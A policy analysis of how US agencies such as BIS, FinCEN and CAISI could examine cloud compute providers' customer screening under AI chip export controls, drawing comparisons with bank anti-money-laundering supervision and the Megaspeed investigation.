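An earlier Commerce proposal, from January 2024, looked much more like bank supervision. It would have required US companies that rent out cloud infrastructure to have a written program for identifying their foreign customers and those customers' beneficial owners, and to make sure their foreign resellers had one too. Providers would also have had to report when a foreign customer trained a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks.

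Each provider would have certified its program to Commerce every year. This would have forced somebody at the company to look at the program, but the company would still have been reporting on itself. Commerce could also have carried out "compliance assessments" of providers it considered risky and recommended improvements. Commerce would have chosen when to carry out these assessments, so a provider that never attracted attention might never have had one.

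The proposal would have covered American providers whose chips never leave the country, a group the November rule appears to miss. It rested on two executive orders. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the later one, which was the basis for the reports on AI training. Commerce appears never to have finalized the proposal.

In January 2026 the House also passed the Remote Access Security Act, by 369 votes to 22. The bill would add remote access to the activities that BIS can control under export law. BIS could then regulate the rental itself, including rentals of chips in the United States, instead of regulating the chips according to how a data center uses them. The bill would also give BIS a firmer answer to anyone who challenges the November rule by citing the agency's earlier position. Another bill, the Cloud Security Act, followed in June 2026. Neither appears to have become law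 by early December.

The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS more authority but would not itself require providers to run a compliance program or undergo examinations. BIS could try to add such duties by regulation.

### Licenses and penalties instead of examinations

The November rule makes providers comply mainly through licenses and the threat of penalties. BIS sees a provider's customer checks when the provider applies for a license or when BIS investigates a suspected violation. At other times, BIS can demand records and visit data centers, but it has few people to do so. Its summary of the rule mentions no required AML-style program, independent testing or regular examinations. BIS publishes advice on export compliance programs, including training and audits, but such programs are voluntary for most companies.

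The table compares the main approaches.

| | What the company must have | How the government checks |
|---|---|---|
| Banks under the BSA | A written program with independent testing | Recurring examinations |
| November 2026 rule | "Robust due diligence" and, for some customers, a license | License applications and investigations |
| 2024 proposal | A written customer identification program | Annual certifications, and assessments when Commerce chose |

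One compute provider might trace every large customer's ownership and check again each year, while another accepts whatever address the customer enters on a web form. If neither knows of a customer that requires a license, neither will apply for one, and they will look the same to BIS. If bank examiners supervised these providers, they would find the second one's empty files on their next visit, whether or not it had ever rented chips to a forbidden customer.

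The knowledge standard may discourage providers from asking questions. A provider that asks for an ownership chart and finds a Chinese parent has to get a license or drop the customer, while one that never asks can say it didn't know. Export law counts deliberate ignorance as knowledge, but BIS has to discover the rental and prove that the ignorance was deliberate. A bank gains less from not asking, because an inadequate anti-money-laundering program is itself a violation.

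Relying on penalties lets the provider choose the checks that work best and skip paperwork that would only satisfy an examiner. But the provider has a reason to pay for checks only if it expects BIS to catch violations. Suppose effective screening costs $1 million a year and a violation would lead to a $20 million penalty. If the chance of getting caught is 2% a year, the expected penalty is $400,000, so a provider interested only in profit would skip the screening. At 10%, the expected penalty would be $2 million and the screening would pay for itself. Regular examinations could raise the chance of getting caught. BIS could also cut off a violator's supply of chips, which could cost a growing provider far more than $20 million.

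Penalties also work better when companies know what the agency expects. According to *Mind the Gap* (Powers, 2026), Commerce has recently emphasized enforcement and engaged less with industry. A compute provider that makes an honest mistake about the threshold may first hear about it from an investigator, whereas a bank that misunderstands a rule may learn about it from an examiner's private comment.

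Licenses can include stronger conditions. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, published in January 2026, lets BIS consider licenses to sell certain chips to China, including the H200. Among other conditions, the buyer must use "rigorous" know-your-customer procedures to keep unauthorized parties from using the chips remotely. The rule also calls for outside testing of the chips before they leave the United States, but not of the buyer's procedures. BIS could similarly require an independent test of a provider's customer screening before it grants or renews a license under the November rule.

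The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has also offered data centers a form of advance approval. Under its *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024), a data center abroad could qualify once and then receive chips without a separate license for each shipment. BIS modeled this on an older program that required approved companies to accept on-site reviews by US officials. Such reviews are the closest thing in export control to a bank examination, but they cover only companies that apply for approval, and a provider with weak customer checks has little reason to apply.

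## Which agency could examine cloud providers

Several US agencies already deal with cloud providers. BIS enforces the November 2026 rule on remote access, the banking agencies can inspect the services that cloud companies sell to banks, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office in the Commerce Department, tests AI models. FinCEN has little to do with the cloud industry, but it has the most experience making private companies identify their customers. None of these agencies regularly examines how a cloud provider screens the people who rent its chips.

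### What the examiner would need

The record of bank supervision suggests seven requirements:

- a legal right to inspect a provider without suspecting it of anything
- technical staff who understand chips, clusters and usage logs
- the power to punish violations, which the IRS lacked when it examined money transmitters
- legal protection for confidential data, such as a provider's customer list
- steady funding
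- distance from the industry
- some reach over data centers abroad, where the November rule mainly applies.

The first matters most, because investigators often learn of a forbidden customer by chance. Issues in Science and Technology's *Closing the Remote Access Loop* describes how Shenzhen University, which has links to the Chinese government, used restricted Nvidia chips through Amazon's cloud. The case became public only because Reuters journalists searched Chinese procurement documents.

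Riggs Bank in Washington shows why examiners' independence from the industry matters. OCC examiners found weaknesses in its AML program for years without taking formal action, and in 2002 the examiner in charge retired and went to work for the bank. In 2004 Congress barred senior examiners from working for a bank within a year of examining it.

The table gives a rough comparison of the existing candidates.

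| | BIS | FinCEN | Banking agencies | CAISI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection without suspicion | Yes, under export law | Yes, but only of businesses under the BSA | Yes, but only of services to banks | No |
| Technical staff | Some engineers | Mostly financial expertise | Specialists in bank technology | Yes, mainly on AI models |
| Sanctions | Fines and export bans | Fines | Mostly through the bank | None |
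| Confidentiality | Protected by law | Protected by law | Protected by law | Depends largely on agreements |
| Funding | Annual, from Congress | Annual, from Congress | Fees and other income of their own | Annual, from Congress |
| Distance from the industry | Its department also promotes exports | Good | Good | Depends on companies' cooperation |
| Reach abroad | Officers overseas and control over chip supply | Contacts with foreign counterparts | Through banks and foreign supervisors | Little |

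### BIS: broad powers and a small staff

BIS has the best legal starting point. The U.S. Code's *§ 4820. Enforcement* lets the Commerce Secretary "require, inspect, and obtain books, records, and any other information" from anyone subject to export-control law. The provision doesn't mention suspicion. It also lets the Secretary compel testimony and conduct investigations abroad where the applicable law allows.

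In practice BIS uses these powers less directly than a bank examiner would. Under BIS's recordkeeping rules, officials first encourage a company to cooperate voluntarily. If it refuses, they can issue a subpoena, and if it ignores the subpoena, the department can go to court. A reluctant provider could therefore delay an inspection for some time.

It is also unclear which providers are "subject to" export-control law when they rent out chips. The November rule avoids part of the problem by regulating the chips themselves. Morrison Foerster explains that the rule applies to whoever holds the chips, even a company that had no part in the original export, and still applies after they are built into foreign-made equipment. BIS therefore has a good claim to see the records of a data center in Portugal that uses American chips, but a weaker claim to see those of a data center in Virginia whose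 chips never leave the country.

The Remote Access Security Act would strengthen that claim, but the House and Senate versions differ in which services they cover. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, compares them in *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*. The Senate version covers only the rental of basic infrastructure, but many providers also sell managed platforms, where a customer could train the same model without running the machines. IAPS recommends adding platforms to the bill. Without that change, an examiner might have the right to see only some of a provider's customer files.

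BIS's sanctions are strong enough for even the largest providers. The maximum civil fine is $300,000 per violation, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction if that is higher. BIS can also ban a company from receiving American exports. The law generally requires BIS to keep license and enforcement information confidential, which would protect much of what an examiner collected.

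BIS has far fewer people than these powers call for. *FY27 BIS Budget* (Kessler, 2026) reported that its enforcement unit had 299 positions, a budget of $122 million and 25 officials stationed overseas. Kessler, who heads BIS, told Congress that these resources were "spread too thin". *BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025) put the average agent's workload at 26 cases and 19 leads. That workload leaves agents little time to visit companies that are not suspected of violations.

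### Why an end-use check is not an examination

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s closest equivalent to a bank examination is the end-use check, in which an official visits a foreign company to see whether it is using an American product as promised. BIS's *Annual Report to Congress* counts 1,840 checks in 73 countries in fiscal year 2025, all but 54 of them after the goods had shipped. Export control officers based at US embassies and consulates carried out about 88% of the checks.

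At a 2026 hearing, Representative Sydney Kamlager-Dove put the number of officers conducting checks overseas at only 11, according to Lokmat Times. Kessler's figure of 25 may include other kinds of official or more recent postings. If 11 officers did 88% of the checks, each did about 147 a year, or nearly three a week. That pace may leave enough time to confirm that a server is where it should be, but not to review a data center's rental contracts.

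An end-use check also doesn't show who is using the chips. If a data center in Portugal bought 4,000 chips and the officer finds all 4,000 in their racks, the chips haven't gone to China. But the data center could still be renting 1,500 of them to a Chinese company. To find that out, the officer would need the customer files and somebody who could compare them with the usage logs.

BIS's record on its existing checks is discouraging. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement* (2026) covers checks related to Russia and Belarus in fiscal years 2022 and 2023. BIS rated 544 of the 676 checks favorable and 38 unfavorable. It could not verify what had happened in the other 94, about one in seven of the total, for example because the company didn't cooperate or the officer couldn't find it.

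The auditors found that BIS specialists had no consistent way of choosing which shipments to check. Most of those they interviewed did not know about or use the agency's targeting guide. One searched transactions from the past 12 months, while another went back five years. The specialists searched millions of shipping records largely by hand and kept no supporting records of their analysis. A bank examiner, by contrast, has to record which accounts they sampled and why.

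A second audit, the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement Efforts* (2026), found that officers verify less than 1% of the items exported to China and Hong Kong each year. Bank examiners also read only a few files, and a small sample can be adequate if the agency chooses it carefully and keeps track of the results. But the audit found that managers had not made sure that open verifications took place. BIS accepted both of this audit's recommendations and four of the six in the first.

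### Money and motives at BIS

BIS's funding is rising but unpredictable. Congress roughly doubled it between 2013 and 2024, and about 60% of the increase came in 2022 and 2023, partly in response to Russia's invasion of Ukraine. GAO found that BIS had no long-term plan for the staff it needs. For fiscal year 2026, BIS requested $303 million and received $235 million. It requested $450 million for 2027, according to Torres (2026), a trade lawyer. A bill described in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* would provide $414.2 million.

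Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick argued that new enforcement agents would pay for themselves through fines, according to Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026). That may be true for agents, since total penalties rose from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025. But fines are a poor way to judge examiners, because a good examiner might visit ten careful providers, correct some small mistakes and bring in no fines. Income from fines is also erratic because a few cases produce most of it, such as a 2026 settlement with the equipment maker Applied Materials worth $252 million.

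Examinations would be cheap by comparison. BIS's enforcement budget is about $410,000 per position, including overheads. At that rate, the 12 examiners that 20 large providers might need would cost about $5 million a year, less than 3% of the $179 million increase that Kessler sought for enforcement. If fees covered this, each provider would pay an average of $250,000 a year. Examining foreign data centers would add travel costs and many more firms, but money is probably not the main obstacle.

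BIS's other work may be a bigger problem. The bureau also runs the investigations behind tariffs on steel, cars and other goods, and has opened more than a dozen since 2025. Its annual report lists AI partnership deals with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates as achievements. An agency that helped negotiate a chip sale might be slow to find that the buyer doesn't check its customers.

The Office of Information and Communications Technology and Services, part of BIS, already supervises whole industries rather than individual suspects. It enforces a ban on Chinese and Russian software in American passenger cars, and Kessler said BIS would consider similar regimes for other sectors once that work becomes routine. An examination unit might fit better there than among the criminal investigators, because a provider is likely to be more guarded with an agent who may be building a case against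 it.

### The Treasury and FinCEN

The Treasury helped write the November rule, which shows that it has influence over compute policy and some interest in it, but not that it could examine cloud providers. BIS still handles the licenses and brings the enforcement cases.

FinCEN has decades of experience with customer due diligence, beneficial owners and suspicious activity reports, which BIS lacks. But its staff is small. Egan and Heim cited the 2024 federal budget, which included $229 million for FinCEN and funding for 350 staff. By January 2026 FinCEN had only about 225, none of them bank examiners. If Congress told FinCEN to examine cloud providers, FinCEN would have to build an examination staff or ask another agency to do the work.

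FinCEN would be better suited to comparing reports from cloud providers with reports from banks. Suppose a new company in Singapore rents 700 H100s and tells its provider that European investors fund it, while its bank reports large unexplained transfers from Shenzhen. Neither the bank nor the provider would have both facts, but FinCEN would. It already cooperates with BIS in a similar way. Since 2022, the two agencies have asked banks to mark reports on suspected export-control evasion with special codes so that investigators can find them.

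### What bank examiners can see at a cloud company

The banking agencies have thousands of examiners, some of whom specialize in information technology, and a legal right to examine the work cloud companies do for banks. Under the Bank Service Company Act of 1962, when a bank hires an outside firm for clerical, bookkeeping, accounting, statistical or similar work, the bank's supervisor can examine that work as if the bank were doing it on its own premises. Congress was thinking of companies that sorted checks and posted interest, but the agencies now apply the law to cloud computing.

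In April 2019, examiners from the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond visited an Amazon facility in Virginia. The Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon employees escorted them and let them read documents on the company's laptops, but did not let them take anything away. Banks routinely give examiners far more. The visit suggests that a legal right to examine a large technology company may not be enough if its staff are unused to supervision.

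The law would be little help with screening compute customers in any case, because it covers only the service that the provider performs for the bank. Suppose a cloud company runs a bank's payment system in one building and rents a startup 5,000 AI chips in the next. The examiner can ask whether the payment system has a backup and who can get into it, but not who owns the startup, because renting chips to the startup is not a service to the bank.

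The agencies also have limited means of punishing the provider. They mostly act through the banks, which must manage the risks of their suppliers and can switch providers. The agencies share their examination reports on a provider with the banks it serves. This is sensible when a report covers the safety of the bank's own data, but a provider would object to sharing a report about its other customers. The NCUA has had no power to examine these firms since a temporary law granting it expired at the end of 2001.

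### How Europe and Britain supervise cloud companies

The European Union has gone further by letting financial regulators directly supervise important technology suppliers under its Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025. Three EU financial authorities decide which suppliers are critical to banks, insurers and investment firms, and one authority becomes the "lead overseer" of each critical supplier. In November 2025 they named the first 19, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

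A lead overseer can demand documents, interview staff and inspect premises without suspecting a violation. If a supplier obstructs it, the overseer can impose a daily penalty of up to 1% of the supplier's average daily worldwide revenue, for up to six months. For a company with annual revenue of €36.5 billion, the penalty could reach €1 million a day, or about €180 million over six months. Suppliers also pay fees to fund their own oversight.

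Once the overseer finds a problem, it can only make recommendations, and the supplier has 60 days to agree to follow them or explain why it won't. As a last resort, national regulators can order banks to stop using the service, but that threat is hard to carry out against a supplier that hundreds of banks depend on. Compute regulators would have an advantage here, because they could order a provider to drop one suspicious customer without disturbing the others.

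Under DORA, an overseer can inspect a supplier's premises outside the EU only if the supplier consents and the host country's authorities, once notified, don't object. The EU therefore lets banks keep using a foreign supplier it classes as critical only if the supplier sets up a subsidiary in the EU. The United States could similarly require foreign data centers to accept inspections and keep their customer records available as a condition of receiving chips. Host governments might still object to American officials reading the files of local companies, particularly if the United States would refuse the same request from them.

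Britain has a similar law but had done less with it by early 2026. Its Treasury decides which suppliers are "critical third parties", and the Bank of England and two financial regulators then supervise them. These regulators can gather information, give directions, and restrict or stop a supplier's services to financial firms, but they can't fine the supplier. The detailed rules took effect in January 2025. That October, a failure at Amazon's cloud business disrupted several British banks, and a parliamentary committee asked why the Treasury had not put Amazon under the new regime. In January 2026 the committee complained that the Treasury still had not named any suppliers.

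Both regimes aim to keep banks running if a supplier breaks down or suffers a cyberattack, so neither covers who the supplier's other customers are. They are useful to a compute regulator mainly as evidence that large cloud companies can operate under direct supervision.

### CAISI and the case for a new body

CAISI has some of the government's strongest expertise in AI. It belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards and has no power to enforce them. AI companies give CAISI access to their models through voluntary agreements. In 2024, Congress set aside up to $10 million for CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, which is less than a tenth of what BIS now spends on enforcement.

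CAISI's staff mostly specialize in testing models for dangerous abilities. They would need to learn about corporate ownership, but they could help an examiner judge whether a customer's pattern of chip use looks like training a model or serving one to users. They could also design technical tests of a provider's monitoring. Giving CAISI the power to punish companies would be riskier, because developers might then share less with it voluntarily.

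Some of the earliest proposals favored a new agency. Microsoft's 2023 blueprint for governing AI suggested one that would license both the most capable models and the data centers that run them. Microsoft is one of the largest owners of such data centers, and licensing could burden its smaller competitors more, so its support is only weak evidence that the idea is good for anyone else. A bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025 would have the Department of Energy test advanced AI systems. The bill concerns developers, but the department's laboratories run some of the world's largest supercomputers, so the department may have more people who understand big clusters than BIS or CAISI. The 2026 plans for an industry-funded regulator also concern developers and their models.

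Egan and Heim proposed a new unit in the Commerce Department, a middle option between BIS and a new agency, to design and enforce the scheme. It would draw on expertise from BIS, NIST, FinCEN, industry and researchers, and work closely with the Defense and State Departments. They hoped outside experts would keep the industry from capturing it. The unit would be faster to set up than an independent agency and could use some of Commerce's existing powers, but it would answer to the same Secretary who promotes American technology abroad.

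Supporters of customer checks often don't say who should examine the providers. The article in Issues in Science and Technology, by a fellow at the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposes that providers verify their customers and report to "federal authorities", as banks do. IAPS focuses on BIS's authority to regulate cloud access. Both approaches would give the government more information or more power, but a provider could still neglect its checks for years before anyone noticed.

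A new agency could be designed with all seven qualities, but setting it up would take time. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) opened in July 2011, a year after Congress created it, even though it could take over examiners from existing agencies. No comparable group of compute examiners exists. An independent source of money also doesn't guarantee steady funding. The CFPB draws its budget from the Federal Reserve instead of asking Congress each year, yet in early 2025 its acting director requested no money for the next quarter.

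### One agency writes the rules, another examines

No existing agency has everything needed to examine cloud providers, so Congress might divide the work, as it did for banks. BIS could keep writing the rules and issuing penalties while another agency examines the providers. Each agency could then do what it knows best, and examiners who didn't write a rule may be more willing to report that it doesn't work.

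When one agency writes the rules and another examines for compliance, the rule-writing agency may not learn what examiners find. FinCEN and the banking agencies did not sign an agreement to share information on significant violations until 2004, after the Riggs case and 34 years after Congress passed the BSA. The examining agency may also put its own mission first and lack the power to impose fines, as the IRS did.

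Firms can also get contradictory instructions. Suppose an examiner accepts a provider's practice of checking ownership once, when the customer signs up. If BIS later decides that "robust due diligence" requires a new check every year, the provider could face a penalty for a practice its examiner had approved. The Treasury and National Security Council officials who wrote the November rule may interpret its terms in yet another way.

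Having one agency write the rules and another examine firms makes most sense when the second agency's examiners already visit those firms. The CFPB writes consumer-protection rules for all banks, but leaves those with $10 billion or less in assets to be examined by the banking agencies, which already visit them. Nobody regularly visits cloud providers to look at their customer files, so splitting the work would have the drawbacks of a divided system and save few visits.

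The simplest arrangement would therefore be an examination unit inside BIS, separate from its criminal investigators and from the officials who negotiate chip deals. CAISI or the Department of Energy could lend it engineers, and FinCEN could compare the unit's reports with those from banks. Congress would need to give the unit a clear right to inspect providers in the United States as well as abroad, provide it with its own fee income, and require a minimum number of examinations a year. Without that minimum, BIS could easily move the examiners to its backlog of cases whenever a large investigation came up.

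## What an examination of compute customer screening would look like

No US agency yet examines how compute providers screen their customers, so the examination below is hypothetical. It assumes that Congress has created an examination unit inside BIS and that foreign data centers must accept inspections to get American chips.

### A model examination

The provider is a hypothetical Portuguese company that rents out 40,000 H100 chips to 600 customers. Twelve customers each rent more than about 760 chips, the level at which the provider may need a license, and together they rent 30,000. Another 40 customers rent between 100 and 760 chips each. The other 548 rent about 2,000 in total.

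The examiner plans the review around how many chips each customer rents. A bank examiner can read only a tiny share of a bank's accounts, but this examiner can cover 75% of the chips by reading the files of all twelve large customers. The examiner also reads the files of six customers who rent between 500 and 760 chips, because anyone trying to avoid the threshold would probably stay just below it. The examiner then picks another 20 files at random from the remaining customers, so that even the smallest could be checked.

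The table divides up the 1,000 hours a year suggested earlier for a large provider.

| Task | Hours |
|---|---|
| Files of the 12 largest customers | 480 |
| Files of the six customers just below the threshold | 120 |
| 20 files chosen at random | 80 |
| Counting the chips | 80 |
| Resellers | 100 |
| Fictitious applications | 60 |
| Report and follow-up | 80 |

The chip count starts from the manufacturer's sales records, not the provider's own records. The examiner picks serial numbers from the sales records and looks for those chips in the racks, then picks chips in the racks and looks for them in the sales records. A missing chip may have gone back for repair, but the provider should have paperwork showing that.

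One large customer is a Dublin software company that rents 1,800 chips. The provider's file contains the customer's own ownership chart, which ends at a holding company in Luxembourg. The examiner checks the Luxembourg register and finds that the holding company belongs to a Cayman Islands company whose owners are not public, so the examiner looks at who pays the bills, who negotiated the contract and where the engineers log in. If the payments, negotiators and logins all trace back to the head office of a Shenzhen company, the provider probably needed a license and should have checked who owned the Luxembourg company.

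A reseller rents another 3,000 chips and has promised in its contract not to serve forbidden customers. The provider has never asked who the reseller's customers are. The examiner asks for a list of them, traces the owners of the five largest, and checks whether any of them also resell. The examiner can do this only if the contract gives the provider a right to the list, so if that clause is missing, the examiner reports it as a finding.

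Meanwhile, the unit has sent the provider four fictitious applications. One comes from a Singapore company with its paperwork in order and a bank account in Shenzhen, one from a reseller that won't name its customers, and one from two startups with the same owner, each asking for 400 chips. The fourth is harmless and serves as a comparison. Egan and Heim suggest another test case, in which an AI system tries to rent computing power for itself with no legal entity behind it.

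A provider with twelve large customers would notice dozens of fake ones, so the unit can't measure one provider's miss rate precisely, but it can pool results across providers. If 20 providers each received three bad applications and caught them all, the average miss rate for such cases would probably be below 5%. The unit could hire an outside firm to send the applications. BIS's January 2026 rule on chip sales to China already sets terms for independent testing. The laboratory chooses its own sample and must meet conflict-of-interest requirements, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

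The examiner records in the report how long each weakness lasted and whether the provider had already noticed it. The Dublin case goes to BIS's enforcement staff. The provider gets 60 days to obtain the reseller's customer list, and six months later the unit sends new fictitious applications to see whether the fixes work. If the provider has ignored a written finding, the unit must refer the provider for a penalty.

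Host governments might resist such visits. But they have some reason to cooperate, because the Bureau of Industry and Security warns in the November rule that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or tighter chip controls.

### What a provider can infer about workloads

The examiner also compares customers' stated plans with how they used the chips. Besides its billing records, the provider usually has measurements of power use and traffic between chips.

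*Governing Through the Cloud*, a 2024 paper by Heim, Egan and six co-authors, argues that such information can reveal how much computing a job used and whether it was large-scale training or everyday use of a model. In training, thousands of chips work in step and exchange results at regular intervals, often for weeks. When a model answers users' questions, small groups of chips work separately and demand rises and falls with the time of day.

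Researchers at MIT have tested a related idea on logs from their own computing cluster, and found that software could often identify the type of neural network from readings of chip and memory use. But the people who ran those jobs weren't trying to hide anything. A customer trying to hide a training run could add pointless calculations or split the training between sites, though either would slow the training somewhat. Newer training methods also make training harder to distinguish from ordinary use, because a model that learns by trial and error spends much of its training generating answers, roughly as it would for users.

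The November rule covers both training and running advanced models, so a provider deciding whether it needs a license has to distinguish language models from exempt recommender systems, rather than training from running. Traditional recommender systems spend much of their time looking up entries in enormous tables, which leaves a recognizable pattern of memory use, but some newer ones use the same basic design as language models. An unexpected pattern is therefore a good reason to question the customer but weak evidence of a violation.

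### Where the comparison with banks holds

Large compute customers are few enough to investigate one by one. Twenty providers like the Portuguese one would have only 240 large customers between them, so examiners wouldn't have to search through mostly false alerts the way banks do.

A customer can weaken this advantage by splitting an order between providers. A single examination unit could match owners and payment details across providers, which the providers may hesitate to do themselves. Egan and Heim recommend that the government explain what information providers can share without breaking antitrust law.

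Resale is a problem in both industries, but in compute a customer can either pass on access to chips that stay where they are or ship the chips to another country. Usage logs may help with resold access, but only the chip count deals with chips that have been moved.

Late detection is a bigger problem for compute than for banking. A late report on a deposit can still help investigators, but cutting off a customer who has finished training a model doesn't take the model back. With 20,000 H100s, a developer could do a training run the size of GPT-4's in about a month. An annual examination could easily miss a run that short, so providers need to check large customers before the work starts and monitor them while it runs, and the examiner's job is to find out whether providers do this.

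Bank examiners can also draw on decades of prosecutions and lists of warning signs. Very few cases of forbidden compute rental are known, and reporters, not examiners, uncovered the one involving Shenzhen University. The Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) count 17 defendants in six investigations under the current administration, but those investigations concern semiconductor smuggling. Until there are more rental cases, fictitious applications will be based partly on guesses. The unit should publish the methods it discovers without naming the providers.

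### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a Singapore data center company, is the hardest case so far for any of these checks. It began as a spinoff of the Chinese gaming company 7Road, according to *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026). Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026) puts its chip purchases from Nvidia at more than $4.8 billion over two years, while Johnson cites reports of $12 billion in deals. The two figures may cover different periods, and neither government's official statement gives a total.

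Commerce began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. The next month Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents carried out an end-use check at the company. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation. In its statement, the US calls the check an "enforcement action", whereas Singapore describes it as voluntary. Neither government has announced what it found.

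Singapore's police and customs have been investigating since February 2025 whether several companies, including Megaspeed, made false declarations when they bought servers. In *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026), Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs says the servers went through Singapore to Malaysia, and police wanted to know whether they went on from there. The police could not rely on the companies' declarations and had to ask for records from abroad. They found insufficient evidence that Megaspeed's former chief executive had committed an offense over the declarations, but warned her for knowingly giving inaccurate information that played down her role in the company. Police are still investigating Megaspeed and six other people.

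US authorities suspect Megaspeed of helping to move Nvidia chips to China, according to The Express Tribune's *US confirms probing Megaspeed over chip exports* (2026). McQue's *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (2026) reported that the company is also suspected of selling Chinese companies remote access to chips. The two activities differ greatly in law, because BIS long held that its rules did not cover remote access. Neither government's statement identifies Megaspeed's customers.

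Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. It says it cooperated with US inspections and has hired an American law firm to carry out a "comprehensive census" of its chips, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026) reported no known charges against the company as of 11 November. On 23 November BIS put Megaspeed and six other companies on its Entity List, so sellers need a license to supply them, which BIS will presumably refuse. BIS cited a "significant risk" of diversion, but Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) notes that BIS did not say any diversion had occurred.

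*Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarizes Bloomberg's reporting, which provides the most specific evidence about the chips. Malaysian trade records show that Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 of Nvidia's GB300 chips in November 2025, five months after Nvidia says it stopped all sales. The count Nvidia had given US officials of the chips its hardware partners sold to Megaspeed was also 50,000 too low. Nvidia said that its inventory checks had found everything in place, but two of the eight data center operators it said it had visited told Bloomberg they had no Megaspeed hardware. This evidence shows how hard it was to establish where the chips were, but it doesn't prove that any went to China.

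A program review at Megaspeed would have shown whether it kept proper records of its chips and customers. The review would probably have exposed carelessness, but a company that meant to deceive could have prepared good records. A review of the sellers might have achieved more. An examiner at Nvidia could have asked how the "no sell" list bound its hardware partners and compared Nvidia's chip count with theirs.

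An ownership trace looks more promising. If Megaspeed's ultimate parent had its headquarters in China, sellers would have needed a license to supply it with advanced chips, whoever its customers were. The link to 7Road was a good reason to ask who owned Megaspeed, and BIS's listing gives "7Road International" as another name for two of the Megaspeed companies. But US officials have been investigating the ownership for more than a year, so checking a corporate registry would probably not have settled it. An examiner could at least have found out whether the sellers asked about ownership before they shipped billions of dollars' worth of chips.

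Seeded applications would have been the least useful. They could have shown whether Megaspeed accepted Chinese customers, but accepting them broke no clear rule at the time, and a fictitious customer can't discover that a server has been removed from the building. They would have worked better on Megaspeed's suppliers, for example with a fictitious buyer who wanted servers delivered to a Megaspeed site after June 2025.

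The most direct check would have been for someone Megaspeed didn't pay to count every chip at every site by serial number. The law firm's census may provide that count, but it wouldn't be independent. Congress may also add a technical check. Lawmakers plan to attach several bills to this year's defense legislation, including the Chip Security Act, which as introduced in 2025 would require advanced chips to have a way of verifying their location.

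### Would paperwork crowd out detection here too?

Critics of bank supervision blame examiners' reliance on records, and one-sided penalties, for a flood of paper that takes resources away from detection.

Much of this argument currently fails for compute. Examiners can count chips, read usage logs and send fictitious customers, so they don't have to rely on the provider's paperwork. The November rule creates no equivalent of the suspicious activity report, so providers have no such reports to flood the government with. Even if 20 providers filed one report a year on each large customer, for a total of 240, three officials could between them spend 20 hours on each report.

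Documenting customer screening for an examiner would take time from the few people who can trace who owns a Cayman company or interpret a usage log, and a small provider might have only one such person. The examiner should therefore accept working notes and ask for new documents only when they would help someone check the screening decision.

Three rule changes could bring back the banks' problem, and one is a mass reporting duty. If those 20 providers had to report all 12,000 of their customers, the agency would need about 140 people to read the reports with the same care.

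If the agency penalized providers only for failing to report customers they should have reported, providers would have the same reason to file defensively that banks have. The agency could reduce this incentive by accepting a reasonable, recorded decision as a defense and by criticizing providers that report everybody.

The third is a low threshold, and the one in the November rule may become low over time. BIS set it as a fixed amount of computing power, so more ordinary customers will cross it as chips improve, much as inflation has increased the number of currency reports. BIS could avoid this by reviewing the threshold every year. Egan and Heim wanted theirs reassessed regularly, partly because developers learn to train models with less computing power.

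### Objections from industry and privacy advocates

Providers can object to the cost of all this, though it is probably not too high for large customers. At $2 per chip-hour, the Dublin company pays about $31.5 million a year, while a 40-hour ownership trace at $150 an hour costs $6,000. That is about a third of what a customer renting a single chip pays in a year, so a provider required to trace every customer would raise its prices or drop its small customers.

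They can also object that customers will leave for providers that ask fewer questions. If every foreign data center had to accept examinations, customers who want American chips would have few alternatives, but Chinese suppliers would gain some business. The objection is stronger against a strict rule than against examinations, which check whether providers follow whatever rule exists.

The privacy objection is that the government would be watching private work in the cloud. The article in Issues in Science and Technology replies that customer checks would reveal who the users are but not the content of their work, and that similar duties for banks don't amount to surveillance of customers' finances. The first point holds for checks of identity and ownership, but the second is less reassuring because banks secretly report customers' transactions to the government.

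Egan and Heim argue that their scheme wouldn't sacrifice privacy because providers already have the usage data. But a customer who gives a provider data for billing hasn't agreed to share it with a government, and the timing and size of a training run can be a valuable trade secret. Examiners could limit the intrusion by reading logs on the provider's premises, taking away only what supports a finding, and reviewing customers below the threshold only if they come up in the random draw or show signs of splitting an order. The law should also bar examiners from demanding a customer's data or model without a court order. Some misuse would then go undetected, particularly by customers with clean ownership who lie about their purpose.
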